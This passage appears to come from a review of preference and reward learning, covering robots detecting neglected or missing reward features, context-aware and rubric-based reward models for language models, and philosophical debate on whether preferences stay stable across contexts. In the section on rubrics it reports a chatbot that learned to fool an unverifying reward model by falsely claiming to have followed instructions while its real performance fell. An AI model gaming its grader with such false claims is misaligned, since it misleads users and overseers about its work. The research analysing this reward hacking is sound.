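where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of feature $i$, and $o_i$ is 0 if the subset includes that feature and 1 if it doesn't. If the observed spread in laptop distance is six times as common among simulated demonstrators who ignored the laptop, every subset that includes the laptop gains a factor of six over the same subset without it. The robot picks the most probable subset. Because the number of subsets doubles with each feature, a language model first removes features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary for the task, such as distance from an apple.

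The robot then says, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop," and asks for new demonstrations that focus on that distance. When it refits the reward, it treats the old demonstrations as weak evidence about the laptop and strong evidence about everything else, and does the reverse for the new ones. Without this weighting, it would treat carelessness about the laptop in the old demonstrations as evidence that the laptop doesn't matter.

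In simulation, a robot arm carried a cup across a table. Four features mattered: distance from a laptop, distance from a person, height above the table and how upright the cup was. The simulated person gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of these features, then up to five more at the robot's request. To score each method, the researchers took the 20 test movements its learned reward ranked highest and measured how good they really were.

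When one feature was neglected, targeted requests did better than requests about random features in all four cases, and nearly as well as a version given the identity of the missing feature. When two were neglected, targeted requests still did better, but the margin depended on the pair. The results were similar after the researchers added four irrelevant objects and had the language model filter them out. A random request names the right one of four features only a quarter of the time, so these results are good evidence that the detection step works. However, the simulated people ignored the neglected features completely, which makes those features easier to detect than ones a real person partly attends to.

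In the study with a real arm, twelve people guided the arm by hand under three conditions. The robot either just asked for a demonstration, first showed how it would move on its own, or named the feature it was unsure about. The researchers chose that feature and always named the right one, so the study did not test the detection step or random questions.

Naming the feature raised the score of the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale from the worst test movement to the best. The other two conditions lowered it by 0.018 and 0.016. These differences were statistically significant but small, and they came largely from the refitting step. When the researchers treated all demonstrations as equally informative, even those from people who had heard the explanation lowered the score, by 0.017. When they refitted all three conditions in the way they had refitted the explanation condition, the remaining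 differences were not significant. Explanations also didn't significantly reduce participants' workload. Only five of the twelve participants liked the explanation condition best, and another five preferred to see the robot's own attempt.

Merker and colleagues report that participants also interpreted the wording differently. When the robot was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some participants demonstrated a safe working distance, which brought the arm closer than before, while others moved it as far away as they could. The researchers suggest showing a picture of the intended behaviour alongside the feature's name.

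In the kitchen, the spread test would probably lead to the wrong question. People beside a cold stove ignore their distance from it, so the distance varies widely and the robot asks how to handle it. A person who looks at the cold burner may well answer that it doesn't matter. If the robot has $hd$ as a feature, its value is zero in every demonstration, and under the test the robot would read that small spread as a sign of careful attention. Inverse reward design reveals the gap more directly, because training leaves the probabilities for $w$ unchanged. A robot could use that signal to choose what to ask about, and then ask, "I have never worked beside this stove while it was hot. Does my distance from it matter then?"

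### When no reward explains what the person does

In the cases so far, the right reward was among the robot's candidates, and the robot only needed evidence to identify it. Sometimes none of the candidates is right. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the robot a way to notice this. Its model of a person includes a number $\beta$ for how closely the person's behaviour fits a given reward. Most methods fix $\beta$ in advance, but this one estimates it together with the reward's weights. If $\beta$ is low under every possible set of weights, the person may care about something the robot doesn't measure. The robot can then stop and ask, or ignore the input and carry on as before.

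In one test, twelve people moved a cup with a robot arm. The robot's features covered efficiency, height above the table and distance from a laptop. When people were told to avoid the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the correct weights. When people instead kept the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, its confidence was low under every set of weights. But from a different starting position, some routes that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot wrongly inferred with high confidence that the person was trying to avoid the laptop.

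Another twelve people corrected the arm by pushing it. One version of the robot estimated its own confidence and ignored pushes that its features couldn't explain, while the other learned from every push. When the pushes concerned a feature that the robot lacked, the first version ended up significantly closer to the intended behaviour. When the robot had the right feature, there was no measurable difference between the two. But ignoring a push didn't teach the robot what the person wanted.

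A missing condition is harder to detect than a missing feature. Suppose the robot measures speed and distance from the stove but not heat, and the person never makes a mistake. The person can take the shortcut, the detour or the slow path over the burner, which scores 0 on both speed and distance. If the stove is hot half the time, the person takes the shortcut half the time and the detour the other half, and never takes the slow path. Equal weights on speed and distance explain this perfectly, so Bobu and colleagues' method would report high confidence. The conflict appears only if there is also a compromise path, such as one that scores 0.6 on both speed and distance. Equal weights now favour the compromise, which the person never takes. Even with the best-fitting weights and $\beta$, the robot predicts the compromise 37% of the time, so its confidence falls. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge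 the general problem that a flexible set of rewards can explain almost any single input, so the robot may need a lot of varied input before no reward in the set can explain all of it.

Acting cautiously and asking questions both fail if the robot does not represent what has changed. A robot without a heat sensor can't tell a hot stove from the cold one it has passed hundreds of times, so it has no reason to slow down or ask. A robot with a sensor can still fail if its reward has a separate heat term but no product of heat and distance. It will learn from training beside cold stoves that the weight on distance is zero. Every reward that fits the data then recommends the shortcut, so worst-case planning does too. The robot in Lavaland could manage without a lava feature only because its 50 numbers changed when there was lava ahead.

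The person may still see something the robot cannot. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, studies repeated interactions in which the human observes a state of the world that is hidden from the assistant, which observes only the human's actions. The paper gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for this setting. For example, a kitchen robot might learn to keep away from the stove whenever the cook reaches for an oven glove.

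An agent can also ask for the concept it is missing. In *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (2018), an agent that infers that its set of variables is too small asks an expert to name another one. In an example about growing barley, the expert might answer that the temperature was high, and the agent then adds "temperature" to its model as a new variable. The agent asks because, if it guessed, it would need a way to retract a wrong guess later. But it asks only after its existing variables fail to explain what it has seen, so a robot beside its first hot stove would not yet ask, because it has not seen anything go wrong.

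## How do reward models for language models take context into account?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what a blood test result means. One answer gives the reference range and lists conditions to rule out, in clinical terms, and another explains the result in everyday language. A doctor would probably prefer the first and a worried patient the second, though both might ask the question in the same words. A reward model trained on comparisons alone receives only the question, the two answers and somebody's choice, so it has to infer who is asking and why.

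For language models, the context is mostly the user's unstated intent, which no sensor measures. Somebody teaching a robot can see whether the stove is glowing, but the annotators who compare chatbot answers usually didn't write the questions, so they often have to guess what the user wanted. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao et al., 2024) reports that agreement between annotators can be as low as about 65%. Without the user's intent, a reward model may rely on whatever visible features went with past choices. In *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026), a reward model trained on ordinary comparisons picked the right answer only 41% of the time on a test where the wrong one tends to be more detailed and better formatted.

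### Choosing a context, then judging

Pitis and colleagues propose first choosing a context, such as "the user is a doctor", and then judging the answers given that context. Others had suggested this before, but Pitis and colleagues work out how errors in the two steps combine.

In their model, the utility of an answer depends on the user's intent, and people choose between answers as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. A question $x$ fits many intents, and a context $z$ narrows them down. Let $p_z$ be the probability of context $z$ given the question, and let $\Delta_z$ be the first answer's utility minus the second's in that context. The average difference is then $\Delta = \sum_z p_z\Delta_z$. A two-step reward model has its own estimates, $\hat p_z$ and $\hat\Delta_z$. Adding and subtracting $\sum_z p_z\hat\Delta_z$ splits its error in two:

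$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \sum_z p_z(\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z) + \sum_z \hat\Delta_z(p_z - \hat p_z).$$

The size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes, so

$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \sum_z p_z\,|\Delta_z - \hat\Delta_z| + \sum_z |\hat\Delta_z|\,|p_z - \hat p_z|.$$

The first term is the error in judging the answers once the context is known, and the second is the error in inferring the context.

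In the blood test example, suppose that the clinical answer is better by 2 for a doctor and worse by 3 for a patient, and that 20% of the people who ask are doctors. The true average difference is −2.0. A reward model that estimates the differences as 1.5 and −2.5, and the share of doctors as 40%, gives an average of −0.9. Its error is 1.1, which is within the bound of 1.3 (0.5 for judging plus 0.8 for inference). If the user is a doctor and the model assigns probability 1 to their being a patient, the error rises to 4.5, of which 4 comes from the wrong inference about the user and 0.5 from misjudging the answers.

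The general bound can be loose. If the plain answer were better by 2.5 for everybody, mistaking a doctor for a patient would do no harm, but the bound's second term would still be 1.0. The bound also measures error against average utility, while an ordinary reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count. Making the contexts explicit lets a developer choose how to combine them.

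How specific a context is affects whether errors come from inferring the context or from judging the responses. With no context, all the error comes from judging. A context such as "the preferred response is the second one" makes judging trivial, but inferring it is as hard as answering the question. Pitis and colleagues suspect that a question has fewer plausible contexts than plausible answers. If so, annotators might do better to write down contexts than to rank answers to ambiguous questions. But written contexts would help only if reward models can use them to judge well.

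### A dataset in which only the context decides

To test this, Pitis and colleagues built the "reasonable preference reversal" dataset, which has more than 20,000 combinations of prompt, context and preference. In one example, a user wants a five-paragraph essay about why pineapple belongs on pizza. One draft covers nutrition and the history of Hawaiian pizza, and the other covers sales and supply chains. The first should rank higher if the criterion is nutritional and historical facts, and the second if it is economic impact. Another version of the dataset replaces the criterion with a scenario. In this example, the user is a high school student writing for either a nutrition class or a business studies competition.

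Each draft is preferred in only one of the two contexts, so a reward model that ignores the context scores 50%, however well it recognises good essays.

| Judge | No context | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base reward model (7B) | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
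| People, on 100 samples | – | 97.0% | 95.0% |

The scenarios are harder because the model has to work out what a nutrition teacher would want. Fine-tuning on the dataset's training portion, mixed with general preference data, almost closed the gap. But GPT-4 Turbo wrote both the training and the test examples, and the researchers had designed its instructions to make the right choice clear. Some criteria nearly describe the winning answer, such as one reprinted in *MiCRo* (2025) that calls for a "technically accurate and detailed explanation of the underlying HTTP requests". On another team's dataset, where the context is a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a chatbot), fine-tuning raised accuracy from 67.9% to 78.7%. This smaller gain is better evidence of a general skill.

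Models also often ignored explicit criteria. One test used real comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers, and added an instruction to rate poor answers higher. A model that followed the instruction would mostly disagree with people's votes. The base reward model agreed with them 64.8% of the time, the fine-tuned one 51.8% and GPT-4 Turbo 39.3%.

The same website provides a rough test of which term in the bound matters more. Without context, the fine-tuned model agreed with 77.2% of people's choices. Agreement rose only to 78.1% when GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and the two answers, but to 90.9% when GPT-4 could also see which answer the person had preferred. Inferring the context therefore seems to be the larger problem, although a context written with knowledge of the choice may just reveal that choice to the model.

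A context that describes the user can be reused for many questions. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo choose answers in the role of five invented users, then infer each user's profile from 2, 8 or 32 of those choices. On average, the fine-tuned model predicted 52.8% of choices correctly without a profile and 80.3% with the true profile. With the inferred profiles it predicted 63.7%, 69.6% and 76.2%, so 32 choices recovered about 85% of the true profile's benefit, though only about half for one of the five users. Real people are probably less consistent than a language model playing a role, so they may need to give more examples.

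### Following a principle that somebody states

Developers can state what they want instead of relying on inference. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that reads a principle, a prompt and several answers, and reasons about them before scoring and ranking the answers. A principle might favour clear language without jargon, or an encouraging tone. The researchers credit SALMON, a 2023 project, with introducing reward models that take instructions.

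The model was trained on 150 principles and tested on 50 others. It ordered 81.9% of answer pairs correctly, close to GPT-4.1's 82.5%, while three ordinary reward models scored between 63.0% and 71.4%. A version trained and tested without principles still scored 67.4%, so many of the pairs must contain an answer that is better under most principles, which makes the test less demanding than preference reversal. GPT-4.1 was one of the four language models whose consensus set the correct rankings, which probably helped its score, though two people checked every ranking.

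A stated principle can also replace preference data in training. The researchers used their reward model, one principle and 2,000 prompts to train a chatbot to refuse harmful requests gently and to refuse fewer safe ones. Afterwards, more of its refusals offered an alternative, and it wrongly refused slightly fewer safe requests.

### Writing the criteria for each prompt

People usually don't state a principle for every prompt, so many recent reward models write their own rubric, or list of criteria. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, describe ReVeR, which writes the rubric from the prompt alone because criteria drawn from comparing two answers can miss a requirement that both fail. The rubric contains hard rules, which an answer either meets or doesn't, and principles, which it meets to some degree. A second model scores each answer separately. The reward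 is the number of hard rules met plus a fraction below 1 for the principles, so the principles only affect the ranking of answers that meet the same number of hard rules. The lexicographic orders of Rustagi and colleagues work similarly.

The second model can run short programs to check hard rules. In one example, a user asks for a college recommendation that contains the letter p at least 15 times. ReVeR counted 16 in one answer and 13 in the other, and picked the one with 16. Another rubric model, Rubric-ARM, wrote the same rule but only read the answers without running a program, and it picked the one with 13 in all six trials.

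ReVeR averaged 69.1% accuracy over eleven sets of comparisons, ahead of Rubric-ARM at 66.3% and a much larger reasoning model at 65.8%. Its rubrics did less well when Liu and Wang compared them with rubrics that experts had written from the same prompts. On chat prompts, an earlier version of ReVeR included 31% of the experts' criteria, and 38% of its own criteria matched one of theirs. The researchers then trained it further, with a reward for rubrics that led to the preferred answer. Its average accuracy rose by one point, but it now included only 27% of the experts' criteria, and only 29% of its own matched one of theirs. The new rubrics left out some explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, and added generic qualities such as accuracy. Generic qualities can separate two answers that meet the same hard rules, so the training rewarded them even where they described the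 user's request less well.

A reward model that can't check its criteria is also easy to fool. After Liu and Wang trained a chatbot with rewards from Rubric-ARM, it explicitly claimed to have followed the instructions in 56 of its 541 answers on an instruction-following test, up from one before training. Its score on the test fell from 77.0% to 73.8%.

### Does the verdict follow from the criteria?

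A reward model can write sensible criteria and still choose the winner for other reasons. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this by comparing a model's judgement on each criterion with reference evaluations drawn from people's written feedback. Training that rewarded only the final choice raised the accuracy of that choice from 72.8% to 74.9%, but lowered accuracy on the separate criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%. The model was apparently choosing a winner first and then writing judgements to match.

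STEP-GRM addresses this with a second model that is given the prompt, both answers and a single criterion. It picks the answer that does better on that criterion or declares a tie, and the reward model receives a higher reward when its own judgement matches. Reference rubrics also guide the training. Together, these changes raised accuracy to 76.7% on the final choice and 65.8% on the criteria. The second model's task is much like answering a contextual feature query.

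These designs have different strengths on the two standard benchmarks. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning, and RM-Bench tests whether a response's style can skew a reward model's scores.

| Reward model | Criteria | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward (27B) | none, gives a single score | 93.8% | 67.3% |
| STEP-GRM (8B) | writes a rubric | 87.2% | 75.7% |
| RewardAnything (8B) | reads a principle | – | 86.4% |

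The RM-Bench scores are weak evidence of how well reward models take context into account. RewardAnything used a single principle for the whole benchmark, that accuracy matters more than style. *RLBFF* (2025) argues that RM-Bench mostly measures correctness, so it introduces a separate test of principles such as avoiding repetition.

Even a very small change to a rubric can affect a model's ratings. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the numbers on rating scales, so that 1 meant "excellent" instead of 5, but left the descriptions alone. They tested seven language models on five benchmarks and compared how much the ratings changed after the reversal with how much they changed when the same model simply rated the answers again. Reversal caused extra disagreement in 34 of the 35 pairings of model and benchmark, and in 30 the increase exceeded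 their threshold of two percentage points. On a set of summaries, Gemma-4-31B repeated its own ratings 97.7% of the time but matched them only 80.8% of the time on the reversed scale. For the more capable gpt-5.4, the figures were 86.2% and 81.9%. Stronger models may therefore follow the meaning of a rubric more closely, though gpt-5.4's agreement still fell by 15.5 percentage points on a ten-point scale.

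### Learning the context from past choices

Some preferences appear only in a user's past choices. A common approach is to put past comparisons in the reward model's prompt and let the model infer the pattern. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested this by swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in the examples, so that they described a user with the opposite taste. After the swap, 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same.

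The models were using the examples, since having them raised accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97% in one case. The researchers suspect that the models had learned shortcuts, such as relying on the topics of a user's earlier questions. Their method temporarily changes the model's parameters for each user. Each past comparison contributes the difference between the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers, so swapping the labels exactly reverses the change. Swapping them changed 78% of the predictions made with this method. On new comparisons from three datasets, the method raised the accuracy of the smaller of two models from 53% to 75%, from 60% to 64% and from 51% to 61%. Both models were tiny by current standards, with about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and all the users were artificial.

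### In-context reward adaptation

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) studies mathematically whether a model that reads the labels properly would always predict a new user's choices correctly, given enough examples. As in the robot examples, the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and each type of person has their own weights $\theta$. The model trains on many types of people, then receives example choices from a new type and has to predict the next choice without retraining.

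Let $f_j$ be the difference between the two options' features in example $j$, and let $z_j$ be 1 or −1 depending on the choice. The model is a transformer with a single layer of linear attention, a simplified version of the mechanism in language models. It averages the examples and predicts the next choice from the result:

$$m = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} z_j f_j, \qquad P(\text{choice}) = \sigma\big(m^\top U f\big).$$

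Training sets the matrix $U$, which then stays the same for everyone. The first theorem shows that training has a single best solution, so the failure described below isn't caused by training getting stuck.

With unlimited examples, $m$ approaches $\mu(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[\tanh(f^\top\theta/2)\,f]$. The predictions are right for everyone only if $U^\top\mu(\theta) = \theta$ for every $\theta$. But $\mu$ is a nonlinear function of the weights, and multiplying it by a fixed matrix can't make it linear. The second theorem shows that for some populations, the model predicts some people's choices with the wrong probabilities, however many examples it has.

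The proof uses one feature, with $f$ equal to 1 or −1. Then $m$ approaches $\tanh(\theta/2)$, which flattens out as preferences get stronger. The correct $U$ is about 2.2 for a person with weight 1 and 6.0 for a person with weight 6. If training settles on $U = 3$, the model predicts that the first person will pick the better option 80% of the time instead of the true 73%, and that the second will do so 95% of the time instead of 99.8%.

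With one feature, the model gets only the probabilities wrong, but with two it can also get the ranking wrong. Suppose a person gives two features weights of 6 and 3, and each example varies only one feature. The person picks the higher value almost every time for both features, so the two averages differ by only about 10%. If $U$ treats the features alike, the model gives them nearly equal weight. It then wrongly predicts that the person would give up one unit of the first feature for one and a half units of the second.

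### How response times remove the bias

People decide faster when they have a strong preference. Sun and colleagues use a standard psychological model in which evidence drifts towards one option at a rate equal to the difference in reward, with random noise, until it reaches a threshold. If $\Delta$ is that difference and $t$ the response time, then

$$\mathbb{E}[z] = \tanh(\Delta/2), \qquad \mathbb{E}[t] = \frac{\tanh(\Delta/2)}{2\Delta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{2\,\mathbb{E}[t]}.$$

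Dividing the average choice by the average time cancels the curved part. For the person with a weight of 6, the average choice is 0.995 and the average time is 0.083, which gives 6 again. The third theorem shows that a model trained on these ratios has a single best $U$ in the limit, and a corollary shows that this $U$ works for any new $\theta$. Because the ratio has to use averages, the guarantee requires many people of the same type to answer each question. Part of the error depends on the number of people, and adding questions doesn't reduce it.

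The experiments compared types of people like those in training with new types.

| Test | Choices only: familiar | Choices only: new | With times: familiar | With times: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated people, linear attention | 93.6% | 78.3% | 87.8% | 89.1% |
| Simulated people, GPT-2 | 92.5% | 69.4% | 90.5% | 87.5% |
| Real food choices, GPT-2 | 67.5% | 63.1% | 71.0% | 70.5% |

The last row comes from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods, with 16 examples available for each prediction. Response times improved accuracy for new people in every test but lowered it for familiar simulated people. They would be harder to use with a chatbot, where the time someone takes to compare two long answers depends heavily on how fast they read. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that reliable response times may be difficult to collect.

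However, they overstate the second theorem when they write that adaptation from choices alone is "fundamentally impossible, even with expressive transformer architectures and unlimited data", because the proof covers only the one-layer model. A standard Bradley-Terry fit to the new person's choices does recover the weights, as long as the features are known and the comparisons vary enough. In the example with two features, choice rates of 99.8% and 95.3% correspond to log-odds of 6 and 3, which are the true weights. In general, the fit finds the $\theta$ for which $\mu(\theta)$ equals the observed average $m$. If the feature differences cover every direction, which the first theorem already assumes, there is only one such $\theta$. The average therefore determines the weights, and the one-layer model fails because it decodes that average with a fixed matrix.

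The theorem doesn't explain GPT-2's drop on new people either, since GPT-2 has many layers and isn't restricted to linear attention. It may have trained on too narrow a population. The experiments don't include a separate Bradley-Terry fit for each new person, which would have been a useful comparison. Response times could still be valuable when examples are scarce. If a person picks the same option in all 16 examples, their choices can't distinguish a strong preference from an extremely strong one, but their speed might.

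### Supplying an intent instead of a temperature

The mathematics of context is much the same for chatbots and robots. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) multiplies a description of the user by the features of an answer, just as the table $W$ of Belogolovsky and colleagues multiplies heat by distance. To describe the context, a robot's designer can add a heat sensor, but a chatbot's developer has to rely on a system prompt, a profile, past choices or a question to the user.

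A user's profile can also be accurate and still not apply. Someone who normally wants short answers may want a long one when learning a new subject. *PairPref* (2026) tests for this with pairs of situations, one where a remembered preference applies and one where it doesn't. A model that always or never applies the preference gets zero on the main measure.

Language models do have the advantage that a developer can describe a new context in a sentence, and the reward model may interpret it correctly without new comparisons, while a robot that learns from comparisons needs examples at different levels of heat. But a model that writes a new rubric for every prompt also sets anew which concerns apply and how much they count. Nothing in that design keeps a user's priorities the same from one prompt to the next, as the fixed weights on calibrated features do.

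## Are high-level preferences really stable across contexts?

Fixed weights help only if a person's priorities stay the same while circumstances change. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues present this stability as an observation and don't test it. Somebody who sends a robot's arm over a cold stove but around a hot one wants different things from the arm in each case. The dispute is about whether the person's underlying priorities have changed too.

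### One ranking behind many preferences

Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, make the best formal case that part of what determines a person's preferences stays fixed. Economists usually take preferences as given, but Dietrich and List derive them from properties of the options. A person forming a preference focuses on the properties that are "motivationally salient" at that moment and ignores the others. The fixed part is a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties. Between two options, the person prefers the one whose combination of salient properties ranks higher.

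Their example is a choice between four cakes, which may be sweet or not and healthy or not. Suppose the weighing relation puts "sweet and healthy" first, then "healthy" alone, then "sweet" alone, then neither. This one ranking produces four different orders of the same cakes:

| Properties that count | Order of the cakes |
|---|---|
| Sweetness and health | sweet and healthy, then plain and healthy, then sweet and unhealthy, then plain and unhealthy |
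| Sweetness only | the two sweet cakes tie for first, the two plain ones tie for last |
| Health only | the two healthy cakes tie for first, the two unhealthy ones tie for last |
| Neither | all four tie |

A person prefers the plain healthy cake to the sweet unhealthy one when both health and sweetness count, but prefers the sweet one when only sweetness counts. The preference reverses even though the weighing relation stays the same.

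The stove example works the same way, with "clear of the stove" in place of health and "quick" in place of sweetness. When the stove is cold, only quickness matters, so the person takes the shortcut. When it is hot, both matter, and the person takes the detour because they rank "clear" above "quick". Someone in more of a hurry would rank "quick" above "clear" and take the shortcut whether the stove was hot or cold, although heat makes clearance matter to both people.

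Dietrich and List prove that two axioms pick out people whose preferences work like this:

1. If two options have the same salient properties, the person is indifferent between them.
2. If more properties become salient but neither option has any of them, the person's preference between the two options stays the same.

The proof compares two states of mind through a shared state, in which a property counts only if it counts in both. Suppose that options $x$ and $y$ have two combinations of salient properties in one state, and that $x'$ and $y'$ respectively have the same combinations in the other. Moving $x$ and $y$ from their original state to the shared one drops only properties that neither of them has, so the second axiom preserves their order. The same reasoning applies to $x'$ and $y'$. In the shared state, $x$ and $x'$ have the same salient properties, as do $y$ and $y'$, so the first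 axiom makes the person indifferent within each pair. The order of $x$ and $y$ must therefore match the order of $x'$ and $y'$. Since the order depends only on the combinations, one ranking of combinations covers every state. The theorem assumes that the shared state is always psychologically possible.

The paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show whether real people satisfy the axioms. A critic could also object that the theory fits any behaviour if we can choose the salient properties afterwards. Dietrich and List reply that the theory becomes testable if we restrict that choice in advance. For instance, if no more than three properties can count at once, a person can sort options into at most eight ranks. For the stove, the restriction would be a claim about which levels of heat make clearance count.

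A weighted sum of calibrated features needs a stronger axiom than either of these, because anything that contributes equally to both options cancels in the sum. The axiom is that a newly salient property never changes the preference between two options if both have it or both lack it. Dietrich and List show that this axiom, together with a richer set of possible states, gives a weighing relation in which shared properties never affect a ranking. But they decline to assume it in general, because the effect of one property may depend on which others count. Their theory therefore supports stable priorities, but not the particular form that calibrated features give them.

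### Layers of judgement, and layers in the brain

Sen (1967), in *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgments*, calls a value judgement basic for a person if they would hold to it in all conceivable circumstances, and non-basic if some facts would make them give it up. "Keep the arm away from the stove" is non-basic, because most people would give it up if the stove were cold. "Don't damage the gripper" is more general and holds in more circumstances, but a person might still give it up if the gripper were due for scrap.

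We can test whether a judgement is basic by asking the person whether it still holds in one set of circumstances after another. A single "no" shows that it isn't basic, but no number of "yes" answers can show that it is, since there are always circumstances nobody has asked about. We therefore can't prove that "safety before speed" is basic, but a kitchen robot only needs it to hold in the situations the robot will meet.

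Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also draw on psychology for the hypothesis that people build an overall value from features whose importance shifts with context. They cite a 2021 review by O'Doherty, Rutishauser and Iigaya, *The hierarchical construction of value*. Some brain-imaging evidence supports the claim that people build value from features. Iigaya, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Neural mechanisms underlying the hierarchical construction of perceived aesthetic value*, combined computational models with brain scans of people judging visual art. They found evidence that the brain computes a weighted combination of simple and complex features, and that it represents these features in regions from early visual areas up to the prefrontal cortex.

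However, Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, tracked where monkeys looked while choosing between options with several attributes. Many researchers associate the orbitofrontal cortex with overall value, but its neurons encoded the attribute the monkey was attending to, independently of the option's other attributes. *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, a study of people choosing bundles of goods, describes earlier research as inconclusive about whether the brain has a single value signal.

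Context also appears to affect the brain's value signals themselves. *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making* reports recordings from epilepsy patients who were valuing snacks. Activity at some sites tracked the value of the current snack, while the response at others depended on the snacks offered before. *The Neural Mechanisms of Value Construction* reports that when people alternated between valuing single items and bundles, their brains rescaled value to the current range instead of using an absolute scale.

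These findings make it plausible that people handle features separately before combining them. But they are weak evidence that people's priorities are fixed, because a brain could combine features in layers and still change the top-level weights whenever circumstances change.

### Rain, umbrellas and hot stoves

Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, describe the properties that count as a person's motivating reasons. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, objects that many good reasons are not properties of this kind. Suppose somebody is walking with an umbrella because it is raining. Fully described, the alternatives are being dry and warm with an awkwardly placed arm, or being wet and cold with both hands free. The umbrella is worth carrying because it keeps the walker dry and warm. It rains in both cases, and the walker has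 no desire for rain. Rain is a reason only because it affects what the umbrella will achieve.

Heat may be the same kind of reason. A reward that penalises damage to the gripper, like the one considered earlier, can stay the same at every heat level if the robot has a causal model that predicts the damage. On this reading, heat affects only the prediction, and the person's values (speed and an intact gripper) are the same in every context.

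This reading has a practical advantage. If the owner fits a heatproof gripper, a robot that understands why being close to the stove was bad can start using the shortcut at once. A robot with a calibrated feature for stove distance will keep taking the detour until somebody teaches it otherwise, and it can learn the difference only if its state records which gripper it has.

A fixed goal and a causal model are enough when the person cares only about results that the robot can measure and predict. People still have to say how much delay they would accept to keep the gripper intact, but they don't have to say how heat matters. Their judgement is harder to replace when the result is something they feel. A knife passing at arm's length may harm nobody and still make a person uneasy, and no physical model of the knife predicts how uneasy. Schwarz notes that people also care whether taking a biscuit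 would be polite, which is not a property of the biscuit.

Human judgement also helps when the robot has no good causal model. A robot could learn by experiment how heat damages grippers, but it would have to destroy some, and asking a person a hundred questions costs less. The calibrated feature then partly reflects the person's beliefs about cause and effect, including the false ones. Someone who wrongly believed that a stove stays dangerous for hours after use would teach the robot to take a needless detour, and would probably change their answers after learning the facts.

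Dietrich and List argue that new information can't explain all preference changes. A man fighting an alcohol addiction may stay out of a bar because he expects the wine inside to tempt him, even though he doesn't expect to learn anything new about wine. People also switch back and forth between preferences, whereas learning normally rules possibilities out for good. This second argument is weak for stoves, because when a burner cools, the facts change back, so the preferences of a person with fixed goals should change back too. Both arguments are stronger for moods and temptations, where the facts about the options stay the same.

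Dietrich and List see more promise in another way of keeping preferences fixed, in which context changes how a person perceives the options and a fixed preference ranks them as perceived. Someone who sees a caffè latte and an Australian flat white as the same drink will be indifferent between them, and may come to prefer one after learning to tell them apart. Calibrated features have this structure, since the networks correspond to perception and the fixed weights to the ranking. Dietrich and List say that psychologists may have to decide between this description and their original one.

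### Considerations that reverse or combine

So far, context has only made a consideration stronger or weaker, but it can also change whether the consideration counts for or against an action. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy uses the term "holism about reasons" for the view that a feature can count in favour of something in one case and count for nothing, or against it, in another. If something looks red, that is usually a reason to believe it is red, but for someone who knows they have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. A kitchen robot's closeness to people can work the same way. The robot should keep away from people while it is holding a knife, but if somebody stumbles and its hands are free, it should perhaps move closer to steady them.

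A calibrated feature can represent this reversal, because the network's output does not have to rise with distance in every context. But respondents may interpret the robot's question differently. When it asks in which state it "better respects" distance from the person, some may think this means keeping the right distance and pick the closer state, while others may think it means keeping away and pick the further one. A more neutral name for the feature, such as "appropriate distance", would make this confusion less likely.

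A defender of stability can add that the high-level concern never reversed, since moving closer also served the person's safety. Holists doubt that appealing to ever more basic concerns always leads to one that counts in the same direction in every context. Pleasure usually counts in favour of an action, but taking pleasure in someone's suffering makes the action worse. Dietrich and List's weaker pair of axioms allows such reversals, because a weighing relation may rank a property as good in one combination and bad in another. Their stronger axiom rules them out. Allowing reversals means that somebody has to rank the combinations, and ten properties give 1,024 of them.

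Features can also combine in ways that a sum of separate scores cannot capture. Suppose a tilted cup is harmful only near a laptop. The person prefers an upright cup near the laptop but is indifferent far from it, so uprightness should raise the reward only near the laptop. If one score depends only on uprightness and another only on distance, making the cup upright changes their sum by the same amount at every distance.

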